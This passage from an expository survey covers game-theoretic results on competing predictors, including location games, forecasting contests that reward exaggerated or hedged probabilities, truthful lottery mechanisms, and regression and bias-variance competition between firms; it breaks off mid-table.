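Competitors agree more when demand is more lopsided. With demands of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, forty competitors settle at 36, 2 and 2, and two picked at random agree 81% of the time. If most real models give the same answer, they may have bunched together at the expense of users, or they may be matching users who mostly want the same thing. To tell which, a test of the theory needs data on what users want as well as on how similar the answers are.

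The theory also predicts that no competitor will offer a compromise that is nobody's favorite, however many users would find it tolerable. How well this serves users depends on whether they can find a competitor that suits them. A person who wants diagrams and knows which of the ten competitors offer them is well served, but someone who picks a competitor at random gets their preferred kind of answer only 50%, 30% or 20% of the time, depending on the kind.

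### How many competitors the theorems need

Random choice needs more competitors than fixed choice. If ten competitors each independently gave the list, the explanation and the diagram with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there would be an 11% chance that none of them offered a diagram. A competitor with a compromise answer could then pick up some users. The theorem of Frongillo and colleagues for mixed equilibria in which everyone draws from the same probabilities therefore has a higher threshold:

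n > max{43, (32/p₀) · ln(1/p₀)}

Above this threshold, competitors give only best available answers, and the probability of each answer differs from its demand by at most 1/n. For the bicycle example, the threshold is about 258 competitors. The proof works for that number, but the conclusion may well hold for fewer. With 60 competitors drawing in proportion to demand, the chance that nobody offers a diagram is below two in a million.

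Both thresholds depend on the share of users with the rarest preference. If that share is 1%, the threshold for a guaranteed pure equilibrium rises to 200 competitors. If an answer combines ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a table or cite sources, there are 1,024 possible answers. Even if all of them are equally popular, the threshold is 2,048 competitors for the pure result and about 227,000 for the mixed one.

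A market with five or ten large providers and open-ended questions is far outside these limits. The theorems fit better where thousands of people use AI tools to compete for the same audience. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* notes that the theorems also require each user to have a single best position and the number of best positions to be finite. Neither condition holds in the paper's own model of blockchain networks.

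Competitors can still spread out when a threshold isn't met. Suppose that in the bicycle example 1% of users want a video, and take the diagram if there is none. The ten competitors can still settle at 5, 3 and 2, since each has a share of 0.1 and a video would win only 0.01. In general, when n competitors each have a share of about 1/n, an answer that much less than 1/n of users want will probably go unserved. With five competitors, for example, an answer that 5% of users want has little chance of being offered.

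Having few competitors also favors popular answers. Frongillo and colleagues proved that with n competitors, if at least 1 − 1/n of users want the same answer, every competitor gives it in the only mixed equilibrium where all competitors use the same probabilities. With five competitors, the threshold is 80% of users. Each competitor then gets a fifth of those users, or 16% of the total, and one that switched answers could win at most the remaining 20%. With two competitors, the threshold is 50%, so both give the majority's answer, as Hotelling's competitors did.

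Below that threshold, a handful of competitors would still serve minority tastes less often than demand alone would suggest. When only two answers are possible, Frongillo and colleagues' formula for a competitor's expected share gives the equilibrium exactly. If 70% of users want one answer and 30% want the other, each of five competitors gives the popular answer about 80% of the time, and all five give it in nearly a third of cases.

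All of these results assume that users care only about how close an answer is to what they want. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* drops this assumption. In its basic model, computers that add transactions to a blockchain compete for users, who prefer a computer that is close to them but also close to most of its rivals, because those rivals must approve the transaction quickly. The computers all end up in the same place, however many there are. If a separate group approves the transactions, the computers may spread out again. Chatbots' answers could similarly converge if people ask several chatbots the same question and trust an answer more when the others agree with it.

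### Answers made of yes-or-no choices

Other research studies a few competitors choosing among a very large number of possible answers. Each answer is a list of yes-or-no choices, and the distance between two answers is the number of choices on which they differ. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi game on the hypercube because the possible answers are the corners of a cube with one dimension for each choice.

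Day and Johnson (2024), in *Equilibria in a Hypercube Spatial Voting Model*, studied two competitors and allowed some combinations of choices to be more popular than others. If there is a pure equilibrium, both competitors give the majority answer, which takes the more popular side of every choice. This is the hypercube's version of Hotelling's median, but another answer can sometimes beat it. Suppose an answer may include a table, sources and a warning, and users fall into five equal groups. Two groups want none of these features, and the other three each want a different pair. For each feature, 60% of users would rather not have it, so the majority answer includes none. Yet an answer with all three features beats it by 60% to 40%, because each group that wants a pair gets one unwanted feature in the full answer but misses two wanted features in the bare one.

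Day and Johnson proved that this cannot happen if at least three quarters of users agree on every choice. Both competitors then stay at the majority answer. They also studied populations of two groups, where opinions on different choices are independent within each group. In these populations, either both competitors settle on the majority answer, or the best reply to that answer is its exact opposite.

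*Voronoi Games on the Discrete Hypercube* (Stylianou, 2025) covers the case where every combination is equally popular, and allows more than two competitors. With two, every pair of positions is an equilibrium, because by symmetry each competitor gets half the users wherever they are. With three, there is no pure equilibrium if the number of choices is even. If it is odd, there is a pure equilibrium in which two competitors differ on a single choice and the third differs from one of them on every choice. With three yes-or-no choices, the positions could be 000, 001 and 111.

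Stylianou proved Day and Johnson's conjecture that the positions of four competitors are an equilibrium exactly when two say yes and two say no on every choice. Each then wins a quarter of the users. When the positions are not balanced this way, at least one competitor can gain by taking the side that fewer of its three rivals have taken on each choice.

Balance does not determine how similar the answers are, however. With three choices, two competitors at 000 and two at 111 are balanced, an arrangement that closely resembles the pairs at 1/4 and 3/4 on Hotelling's line. Four competitors at 000, 011, 101 and 110 are also balanced, but all their answers are different. Both arrangements are equilibria, so the theory does not predict whether four competitors would duplicate each other.

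Day and Johnson conjecture that for any fixed number of competitors above four, no pure equilibrium exists once the number of choices is large enough. As of October 2025, nobody had proved or disproved this for any such number. If they are right, five providers whose answers differ in many separate features would never reach fixed positions they all wanted to keep.

Competitors could still match demand by answering at random. If every combination is equally popular and a competitor's rivals all choose at random, no combination is better than any other, so choosing at random is an equilibrium for any number of competitors. But this requires perfectly even demand, which is unlikely among real users.

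## The case that competitors misstate their beliefs

When the target is an uncertain outcome instead of a user's taste, a competitor may have to misstate its beliefs to win. Location games predict that, in many contests where only the best forecast wins, a competitor that believes an event is 60% likely will gain by reporting 100%.

### Payment by score

In the 1950s, meteorologists developed proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. The best known is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports the probability r, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then in one common form

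score = 1 − (y − r)²

A forecaster who believes that the event has probability p expects to get

p · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term on the right, a penalty that is zero when r equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.76 for reporting 0.6, 0.75 for reporting 0.7, and 0.60 for reporting 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's belief gives a higher expected score than any other report, as it does here.

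This works as long as the forecaster cares about the score itself. Most real contests give a prize to whoever scores highest, so the forecaster cares only about beating the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report truthfully, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reported anything above 0.9, she would win whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

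A forecaster who reports the true probability can still be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice has the best forecast but cannot win, because Bob is closer if the event happens and Charlie is closer if it doesn't. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time. A different scoring rule would not help her, since on a single yes-or-no event every strictly proper rule gives the higher score to the report closer to the outcome.

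Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled such forecasters and found that one who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. How far she should exaggerate depends on the size of the bonus for winning. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance, and each receives her Brier score plus a bonus if she wins. If both report 100%, each has an expected score of 0.60 and a 50% chance of the bonus. If one reported 60% instead, she would gain 0.16 in expected score but win only 40% of the time. Both therefore keep reporting 100% only if the bonus is worth at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range of the score. With a smaller bonus, they still would not both report 60%, because either could report slightly more and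 win 60% of the time while losing almost nothing in score.

### A shared belief of 0.6

Without the score, the only reward is the prize, which goes to the report closest to the outcome. Every competitor believes the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.6, and everyone knows this. In spatial terms, 60% of the targets are at 1 and 40% are at 0.

With two competitors, Hotelling's result applies, so both report the median target, which is 1. Each then wins half the time. If one went back to 0.6, it would win only 40% of the time.

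Three competitors cannot all stay at 1, because each would win a third of the time, while one that switched to 0 would win 40% of the time. Suppose instead that each of n competitors reports 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. We can find s by considering a competitor that reports 1.

If the answer is yes, it shares the win with every rival that also reported 1. The chance that at least one of the n competitors reports 1 is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and by symmetry each competitor gets an nth of that on average. But a competitor reports 1 only a fraction s of the time, so when it does, its average share is [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] / (ns). If the answer is no, it can win only if all its rivals reported 1 too, which has probability sⁿ⁻¹, and then it has an equal chance with the rest. Altogether,

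chance of winning = 0.6 · [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] / (ns) + 0.4 · sⁿ⁻¹ / n

In equilibrium this must equal 1/n, each competitor's overall chance, because none would randomize between two reports unless both were equally good. Setting the expression equal to 1/n and rearranging gives the formula that Frongillo and colleagues use when only two answers are possible:

0.6 = (s − sⁿ) / (1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ)

For three competitors, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 + s)/3, so s is 0.8.

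This can be checked by hand. Each of a competitor's two rivals reports 1 with probability 0.8, so both report 1 64% of the time, exactly one does 32% of the time, and neither does 4% of the time. A competitor that reports 1 wins 0.04 + 0.32/2 + 0.64/3 = 0.413 of the time if the answer is yes, and 0.64/3 = 0.213 of the time if it is no. Weighted by the probabilities of yes and no, 0.6 and 0.4, its overall chance of winning is one third. A competitor that reports 0 wins 0.04/3 = 0.013 of the time if the answer is yes and 0.64 + 0.32/2 + 0.04/3 = 0.813 of the time if it is no, which also gives an overall chance of one third.

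A truthful competitor does worse. Its report of 0.6 is never the closest unless both rivals are at the wrong end, so it wins 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 of the time. The same is true of any other report strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty for honesty grows quickly with the number of rivals, because all of them have to be wrong at once:

| Competitors | Probability of reporting certain "yes" | Chance of winning in equilibrium | Chance of winning with a truthful 0.6 |
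|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 33% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.4% |

For a belief of 0.6, the mixed-equilibrium theorem of Frongillo and colleagues guarantees that with at least 74 competitors, all of them report only 0 or 1. The last column shows that these strategies are already an equilibrium in much smaller groups, though other equilibria may exist there.

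Every competitor in these contests misstates its belief by reporting certainty it doesn't have. With ten competitors, about 60% of the reports are a certain "yes" and 40% a certain "no", so the average report is about 0.6, close to what the competitors actually believe. With three competitors, the average report is 0.8, which matches their belief poorly.

Learning a probability this way takes many reports. If the reports are independent draws, the average of ten typically misses by about 0.15, and the average of a hundred by about 0.05. A single truthful report would give 0.6 exactly. The winner's report is even less useful, because the winner is almost always someone who reported certainty and happened to be right. Frongillo and colleagues also warn against assuming that extreme forecasts are careless guesses, since they may come from competitors with very accurate beliefs. A person who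 asks one such competitor a question gets an answer stated with certainty, even though the competitor's belief is only 0.6.

The example assumes that everyone has the same information, but real competitors rarely do. Competitors with different information still have an incentive to misstate their beliefs, as the forecasters with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 do.

### Many questions and many rivals

Contests usually add up scores over many questions. This reduces the effect of luck when comparing any two forecasters, but luck can still decide the winner in a large field. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 events that each have a true probability of 0.5, with forecasters scored by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports 0.5 every time scores exactly 25. One who reports 0.3 or 0.7 at random averages 29, with a standard deviation of about 2.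 Among 300 contestants with errors up to about this size, a few will score three standard deviations better than their average through luck. The winning score will therefore be around 23, which the perfect forecaster cannot reach because they always score 25.

Aldous also simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 events whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made moderate errors. It also depends on contestants erring independently, which Aldous considers unrealistic because people who look at the same evidence tend to err in the same direction.

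None of the simulated contestants was trying to manipulate anything, but an accurate forecaster who understood the results would have a reason to add deliberate error, because a wider spread of possible scores raises the chance of an exceptional one. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, did something similar. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he described modeling both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. His account shows that strategic forecasting happens and can win, but not how common it is.

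### Protecting a lead

A forecaster who expects to win, by contrast, may gain by reporting something closer to what her rivals report, because a wide spread of scores can only hurt her. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this hedging and compare it to a sports team slowing the game down when it is ahead.

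In their example, each event is the toss of a biased coin. Suppose every coin lands on its likelier side 90% of the time. One forecaster knows which side that is for each coin. Her rivals don't, so they believe 0.5 for every toss. If she reports the probability r for the likelier side of every coin and a rival reports 0.5 throughout, she wins if

share of coins that land on their likelier side > (r + 0.5) / 2

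This is again the border halfway between the two competitors' positions. She needs more than 70% of the coins to land as expected if she truthfully reports 0.9, and more than 60% if she hedges to 0.7. With nine coins, hedging raises her chance of winning from 94.7% to 99.2%.

Monroe and colleagues proved that such distortions can persist however many events a contest has, contrary to what many people had assumed. In this example, if there are at least 32 coins and her rivals are nearly truthful, she does strictly better by reporting 0.7 than with any set of reports within about 0.04 of the truth on average. There is therefore no equilibrium in which everyone is that close to truthful.

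Aldous has been cited for the view that honesty is best "in the long run". That remark is about a forecaster's expected score, and it is correct in that sense. Later in the same paper, Aldous notes that someone who only wants to win should not be truthful.

The incentive to hedge never disappears, but it can become very small. With 32 coins, the informed forecaster loses to a rival who reports 0.5 about once in 1,200 contests if she is truthful and about once in 180,000 if she hedges to 0.7. Caring even slightly about her score or her reputation for accuracy would probably outweigh that difference. Hedging matters more in short contests, or when a forecaster's lead is smaller but still clear.

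Hedging also requires a lead to protect. Monroe and colleagues find that with a single coin and one rival, the informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely side, while the uninformed one picks a side at random. They have not worked out the equilibrium for more than two coins, so nobody knows whether the leader hedges and the followers extremize, as intuition suggests.

Forecasters are nearly truthful under some conditions. Monroe and colleagues prove this for two forecasters when each is uncertain what the other will report and the following also holds:

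- The difference between their total scores is uncertain enough, with a standard deviation above 4.
- Each believes that the contest is fairly even. Roughly, her chance of winning must stay between 20% and 80% whatever she reports.
- The difference in scores doesn't depend too heavily on a few unusual events.

One event can change the difference in scores by at most 1. If that difference could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to 8, each extra hundredth of a point adds about the same amount to a forecaster's chance of winning. She then maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting her true beliefs. If she is far ahead or far behind, an extra hundredth matters much more for some outcomes than for others, which makes hedging or extremizing worthwhile.

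These conditions are hard to meet. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.2 on events with even odds, it takes about 400 events for the standard deviation to reach 4. The proof's limit on misreporting also shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events. If one forecaster is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest will put her far ahead and break the second condition.

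Monroe and colleagues expect near-truthful reporting to be harder to achieve with more than two strong forecasters. Each then has to beat the best of several rivals, at least one of whom will probably be lucky, so even good forecasters have reason to extremize. They suggest that organizers show less on public leaderboards, because forecasters can only react to being far ahead or behind if they know it. They also conjecture that when there are many events, the highest score still usually goes to one of the best forecasters, even if the reports are distorted. If they are right, misreporting would be tolerable for an organizer who wants to hire the winner but not for one who wants to use the forecasts.

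### Contests and reputations

Economists have long studied these incentives among professionals who forecast inflation or company earnings. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) use one model to study two motives, winning a contest for accuracy and appearing well informed. These motives can push forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose everyone initially expects inflation of 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 4%. If the common expectation and her evidence deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is 3%. In a contest where the closest forecast wins, she should forecast above 3%. Her rivals start from the same 2%, so their forecasts cluster around it, and she would have to share any win there. A forecast further from 2% is less likely to be right, but she would share the win with fewer rivals if it is.

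Now suppose there is no prize, but clients will compare her forecast with actual inflation to judge how good her information was. If they think she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her evidence pointed to 4%. She expects inflation of 3%, so she expects her evidence to look wrong by one percentage point. She would rather they think it pointed to 3%, which they will if she forecasts 2.5%. Concern for her reputation therefore gives her a reason to move her forecast toward the common expectation.

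Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. In equilibrium she can then credibly tell them only roughly what her evidence shows, such as whether it is above or below the common expectation. Her forecasts become less precise but are no longer biased toward that expectation, so the bias is strongest when clients are naive.

Exaggeration can help someone who averages many forecasts. If inflation turns out to be 4% and the forecasters' evidence also averages 4%, their honest forecasts will average only 3%, because each forecaster gives half the weight to the same initial expectation of 2%. Exaggerated forecasts may average closer to 4%. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and two coauthors showed in 2013 that a simple average of strategic forecasts can be more accurate than one of truthful forecasts. But Witkowski and colleagues add that better methods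 of combining forecasts regularly beat simple averages and can make good use of truthful reports.

### What truthful contests cost

One remedy is to pay everyone by score, but organizers like single large prizes because they attract attention and are cheap to administer. Witkowski and colleagues therefore asked whether a contest with one winner can make truthful reporting strictly the best choice. They proved that this is impossible if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. With a single event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she wins whether or not the event happens, wins only if it happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. She has infinitely many possible beliefs, so different reports must often give the same result. With more events, there are more possible results, but still a finite number.

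Their solution is a lottery weighted by scores. With n forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others)

The lottery adapts a payment rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). The rule pays each forecaster according to how far her score is above or below the average of the others' scores. A competitor can't change the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score. In the contest with three competitors and a shared belief of 0.6, each wins a third of the time if all are truthful. If one reports certainty instead, its expected score falls by 0.16 and its chance of winning falls to 28%.

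The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. Among 100 forecasters, one who is perfectly right while all the others are perfectly wrong has only a 2% chance of winning. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a lottery for a point on each event and give the prize to whoever collects the most points. With enough events, the best forecaster almost certainly wins, but the number needed is very large.

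Frongillo and colleagues found in their 2021 paper that this number grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They proposed a different lottery, held once at the end, in which each forecaster wins with a probability proportional to

exp(η · total score)

Here η is a small number that the organizer chooses. A small η makes the choice of winner more random, while a large one gives the prize to the highest scorer almost every time, which brings back the old incentives. When η is below 1/4, a forecaster always does better by keeping each report within 4η of her belief. The mechanism is therefore only approximately truthful, but it needs far fewer events when there are many forecasters.

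The table shows how many events are enough, by the paper's formulas, for a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. This standard is loose, since a forecaster who misses every true probability by 0.3 would still meet it.

| Forecasters | Highest score wins, if all were truthful | Single lottery weighted by total score | Lottery for each event |
|---|---|---|---|
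| 100 | 1,500 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 212,000 | 5.6 million |

These are guarantees for the worst case, and real contests may need fewer events. Frongillo and colleagues find that the number of events the single lottery requires grows as slowly as in an ideal contest without strategic behavior. But their guarantee still requires about a hundred times as many events as the ideal contest. By their count, Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

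The reason is that η is small. In the table, reports are guaranteed to stay within 0.01 of beliefs when η is 0.0025. At that value, after 100 events, a perfect forecaster would be only 1.28 times as likely to win as one who was completely wrong every time. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping low scorers before the lottery, which might allow a larger η.

A competition needs even more events when their outcomes are related. Election results in neighboring districts, for instance, tend to move together, so they reveal less about a forecaster's skill than the same number of unrelated events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that the single lottery still works if each event is strongly linked to only a limited number of others, but the number of events needed grows with the square of that limit. If all the events always turn out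 the same way, no mechanism can reliably find the best forecaster.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used either lottery, and think a major reason is that organizers dislike choosing winners at random. Their own mechanism, which has no lottery, scores forecasters by how close they come to an estimate of the true probability, because they blame the distorted incentives on the noise in yes-or-no outcomes. In the version they prefer, the estimate for each question is the average forecast of the other forecasters with the best ordinary scores, roughly the top 5%.

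In the running example, if the average of the best rivals is near 0.6, a truthful report is nearly perfect and a certain "yes" misses by 0.4. Scoring against this average could work even if the rivals extremize, since the average of many extreme reports can still be close to their underlying belief. It would not work on a single question, because the best-scoring rivals would be those who bet on the actual outcome, and their average would just be the outcome again.

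Srinivasan and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the organizer scores everyone against the true probability itself and if, among other conditions, forecasters' errors are independent and symmetric around that probability. They have not proved that their own mechanism makes forecasters truthful. Under that mechanism, a forecaster might try to guess what the top rivals will report. The researchers consider this unlikely to cause trouble, because outcomes decide who counts as a top rival. But a forecaster who knows something that the top rivals have missed loses by reporting it.

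In data from each of two past tournaments, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions, the mechanism's scores predicted people's errors on other questions better than ordinary scores did. This is good evidence that the mechanism identifies skill more efficiently, but not evidence about honesty, because everyone had made their forecasts under different rules.

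## Predictors trained to win users instead of to be accurate

A trained predictor has less freedom than the competitors in the location games so far, which could take any position. It is a rule that turns what a company knows about a user into an answer, so choosing a rule fixes the answers for all users at once. Two users who look the same in the company's data get the same answer, even if they need different ones. A simple rule, such as a straight line, also cannot fit every curve in the data. Most rules are therefore wrong for some users, and a company that wants to win users has to choose which users those are.

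### Sharing the users a prediction satisfies

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Regression Equilibrium*, imagine websites that predict what apartments will sell for. Each user has an apartment with known features x, an eventual selling price y, and a tolerance t, the largest error the user will accept. A rule f satisfies the user if f(x) is within t of y. A user whom several websites satisfy picks one of them at random, and a user whom none satisfies picks nobody. A website's payoff is

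payoff = average over all users of (1/k if the website satisfies the user, 0 if not)

where k is the number of websites that satisfy that user. Being closer than a rival brings no advantage if both are within the tolerance.

Suppose five apartments look identical in the data but sell for $100,000, $100,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $200,000, and each seller accepts an error of up to $10,000. A website must predict the same price for all five.

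| Prediction | Average error | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 of 5 |
| 150 | 40 | 1 of 5 |
| 200 | 50 | 2 of 5 |

A prediction of 150 has the smallest average error and the smallest average squared error, so ordinary training would choose it, but it satisfies half as many users as either of the others. In Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's illustration, the line that minimizes squared error satisfies 20% of users, while a cruder line that ignores the upward trend in the data satisfies 60%.

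If two websites both predict 150, they share one user and get 10% of users each. If one switches to 100, it gets 40% and the other gets 20%. The other can then get 40% by switching to 200. After that, neither can gain by changing its prediction, and neither website satisfies the user whose apartment sold for 150.

The two websites predict different values because of the tolerance. If each user instead chose the closest prediction, both websites would predict 150, the median, as in Hotelling's game.

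### Why the learning stops

To find its best reply, a competitor first assigns a value to each user in its data. A user is worth one point if no rival satisfies them, half a point if one rival does, and so on. The competitor then looks for the rule whose satisfied users have the highest total value. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that a computer can do this efficiently when the rules are linear and use a fixed number of features, because such rules can produce only a small fraction of the possible sets of satisfied users.

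Competitors that keep making such improvements always reach an equilibrium. The proof gives every situation a score:

score = average over all users of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

Here k is again the number of competitors that satisfy the user, and a user whom no competitor satisfies adds zero to the score. When a competitor becomes the kth to satisfy a user, its payoff and the score both rise by 1/k divided by the number of users. If it stops satisfying the user, both fall by that amount. Any change a competitor makes that raises its own payoff therefore raises the score equally. In the apartment example, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.8.

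With n competitors, the score cannot exceed 1 + ln n, so the improvements must end. If competitors change their rules only for a gain of at least one percentage point, ten of them will stop within 330 steps. They don't need to calculate a best reply, since any improvement is enough. A company that tests new versions on its users and keeps the ones that win more could follow this process without any theory of its rivals.

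Companies train on a sample of users. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that an equilibrium on a large enough sample is probably close to an equilibrium for the whole population, but the guarantee is loose. For two straight-line rules with one feature, their formula requires about 1.5 million examples for 95% confidence that every estimated payoff is within ten percentage points of the true one.

The guarantee also fails if a competitor's rules can be arbitrarily complex. In one example, half the users need the answer 0 and half need 1. Two of the three competitors must give everyone the same answer, while the third can use any rule. The third answers 0 for every user in the shared sample and correctly for everyone else. Its rivals only see it answer 0, so if slightly more users in the sample need 1, both rivals answer 1. They each win a sixth of the users, and the third competitor wins two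 thirds. Either rival alone could have won a quarter by answering 0 instead.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also simulated two competitors that each used a straight line to make predictions on twelve artificial datasets. The competitors ended up with visibly different lines, even when the data followed a single trend. At the lowest tolerance, about half the users got no acceptable prediction.

These results depend on users accepting any prediction within their tolerance. If only the closest prediction wins, there may be no equilibrium, even with two competitors. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz give an example with two competitors who must use straight lines to predict data that fill three squares arranged roughly in a V. Whatever lines they choose, one can switch to another and win nearly two thirds of the users. Two shops on a street always have an equilibrium at the median, so the limits on the rules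 prevent one here. If every competitor has a rule that is right for every user, they can all use it and none can gain by changing, so competition pulls predictors away from accuracy only when perfect accuracy is impossible for them.

### Which errors competition favors

A predictor's errors have two sources. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always guessing too low, and often comes from a rule that is too simple. Variance is error that depends on which data the predictor learned from, and tends to be larger for complex rules. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. A company without rivals that wants to minimize this total has no reason to prefer one source to the other.

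In *Bias-Variance Games* (Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2019), two firms predict the same quantity. The closer one earns 1 minus its squared error, and the other earns nothing. The main theorem covers predictors with normally distributed errors whose mean square is 1. Among these, a firm does better with less bias and more variance, however large its rival's error turns out to be.

Suppose one predictor has no bias and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Both have an average squared error of 1. Against a rival that misses by 0.5, the unbiased predictor wins 38% of the time and the biased one 29%, because the unbiased predictor is very close to the truth more often. It also makes more very large errors, but these don't lower its win rate any more than smaller errors above 0.5 do.

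The theorem is about earnings rather than selection share. If the rival misses by 1.5, the biased predictor wins 88% of the time and an unbiased one wins 87%. The biased predictor still earns less, 0.28 compared with 0.39, because its winning predictions are further from the truth. When Feng and colleagues changed the size of the reward for winning in numerical checks, having no bias remained the best choice on average. But the result depends on how the errors are distributed. When they are spread evenly over an interval, there is an equilibrium in which both firms keep some bias.

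Competition can also make an improvement in accuracy harmful to the firm that makes it. Suppose a rival is almost always right, and a firm's predictions have a bias of 0.5 plus some random error. The firm wins only when the random error cancels the bias. If it removes the random error, for example by collecting much more data, it misses by 0.5 every time and almost never wins.

Feng and colleagues tested whether competing firms prefer variance to bias, using 20,640 observations of California housing from the 1990 census. Each of two firms trained a ridge regression model on its own random half of the training data and could choose among 100 settings that trade variance for bias. Both firms earned more with less bias, especially when the rival was more biased. This supports the theorem for a simple method on data where the true values eventually become known. It is weaker evidence about chatbots,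 because their users often never learn which answer was closest to the truth.

### Better data and fewer choices

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, study what happens when all providers get better information about their users at once, as they could if several companies adapt the same pretrained model and that model improves. Each user needs one particular answer and goes to a provider that gives it, choosing at random if several do or if none does.

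In their example, three providers serve users of whom 60% need the answer 1 and 40% need 0. At first the providers cannot tell users apart. The best single rule is to answer 1 for everyone, which is wrong for 40% of users. But only two providers answer 1. The third answers 0 because this wins it 40% of users, while joining the others would win it only a third. Every user can therefore get the right answer from at least one provider.

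Better data now divide the users into two equal groups. In the first, 40% need the answer 1, and in the second, 80% do. The best single rule is now wrong for 30% of users, down from 40%. The three providers still give both answers in the first group. In the second, all three answer 1, because a provider that answered 0 would win 20% of the group instead of a third. The users in the second group who need 0 no longer have a provider that answers correctly for them, so the error across all users rises from zero to 10% even though the data are better.

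The general theorem uses α(x), the error rate of the best single answer for users whose data look like x. With m providers, the share of users who end up with a wrong answer is

users' error = average over all users of α(x) · 1{α(x) < 1/m}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The formula holds in every pure equilibrium under these conditions:

- There are two possible answers and a finite number of distinguishable types of user.
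- Providers can use any rule that gives each type one definite answer.
- Users always choose a provider that is right for them if there is one.
- α(x) is not exactly 1/m for any type.

As in the location games, a minority smaller than 1/m is not worth serving. With five providers and one type of user, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.15 raises the users' error from zero to 0.15, and the error falls again only as α falls further. With two equally well-known providers, α is never above the threshold of one half, so better data help users as much as they help a single provider.

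Unequal reputations change this. Suppose there are two providers, and when both are right, 80% of users choose the better-known one. The smaller provider gets only 20% if it copies its rival, so it would rather serve a minority larger than 20%. The only equilibrium is then mixed, and users sometimes find both providers wrong. By the paper's formula, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.15 raises users' expected error from about 0.08 to 0.15.

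Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Each image stood for a user who needed its correct label, and three to eight providers trained simple classifiers on features from one of five existing image networks. With two possible labels, a lone provider would make fewer errors with ResNet50 than with the older AlexNet. Users were also better off with ResNet50 when there were three or four providers, but with five or eight they were better off when every provider used AlexNet. With ten possible labels, a lone provider would make more errors with ResNet18 than with VGG16, but ResNet18 was better for users at every number of providers tested. The effect is therefore not limited to the exact conditions of the theorem, but it can depend on the number of providers.

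The most important assumption is that users can tell which provider is right for them. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that users find out by trying several. This is plausible for music recommendations, where users soon notice what they like, but much less plausible for a single question about a drug dose, where the user usually cannot check the answer.

### Platforms that choose among the same models

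Many companies that offer AI services don't train their own models. The design service Canva, for example, uses image generators from other companies. Wei and colleagues therefore study a market with three layers: companies that train models, platforms that each pick one of those models, and users who pick a platform. A platform's payoff is the share of users it wins, weighted by how highly those users score its model.

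In their main example, half the users belong to group A and half to group B, and two platforms choose among these models:

| Model | Score from group A | Score from group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

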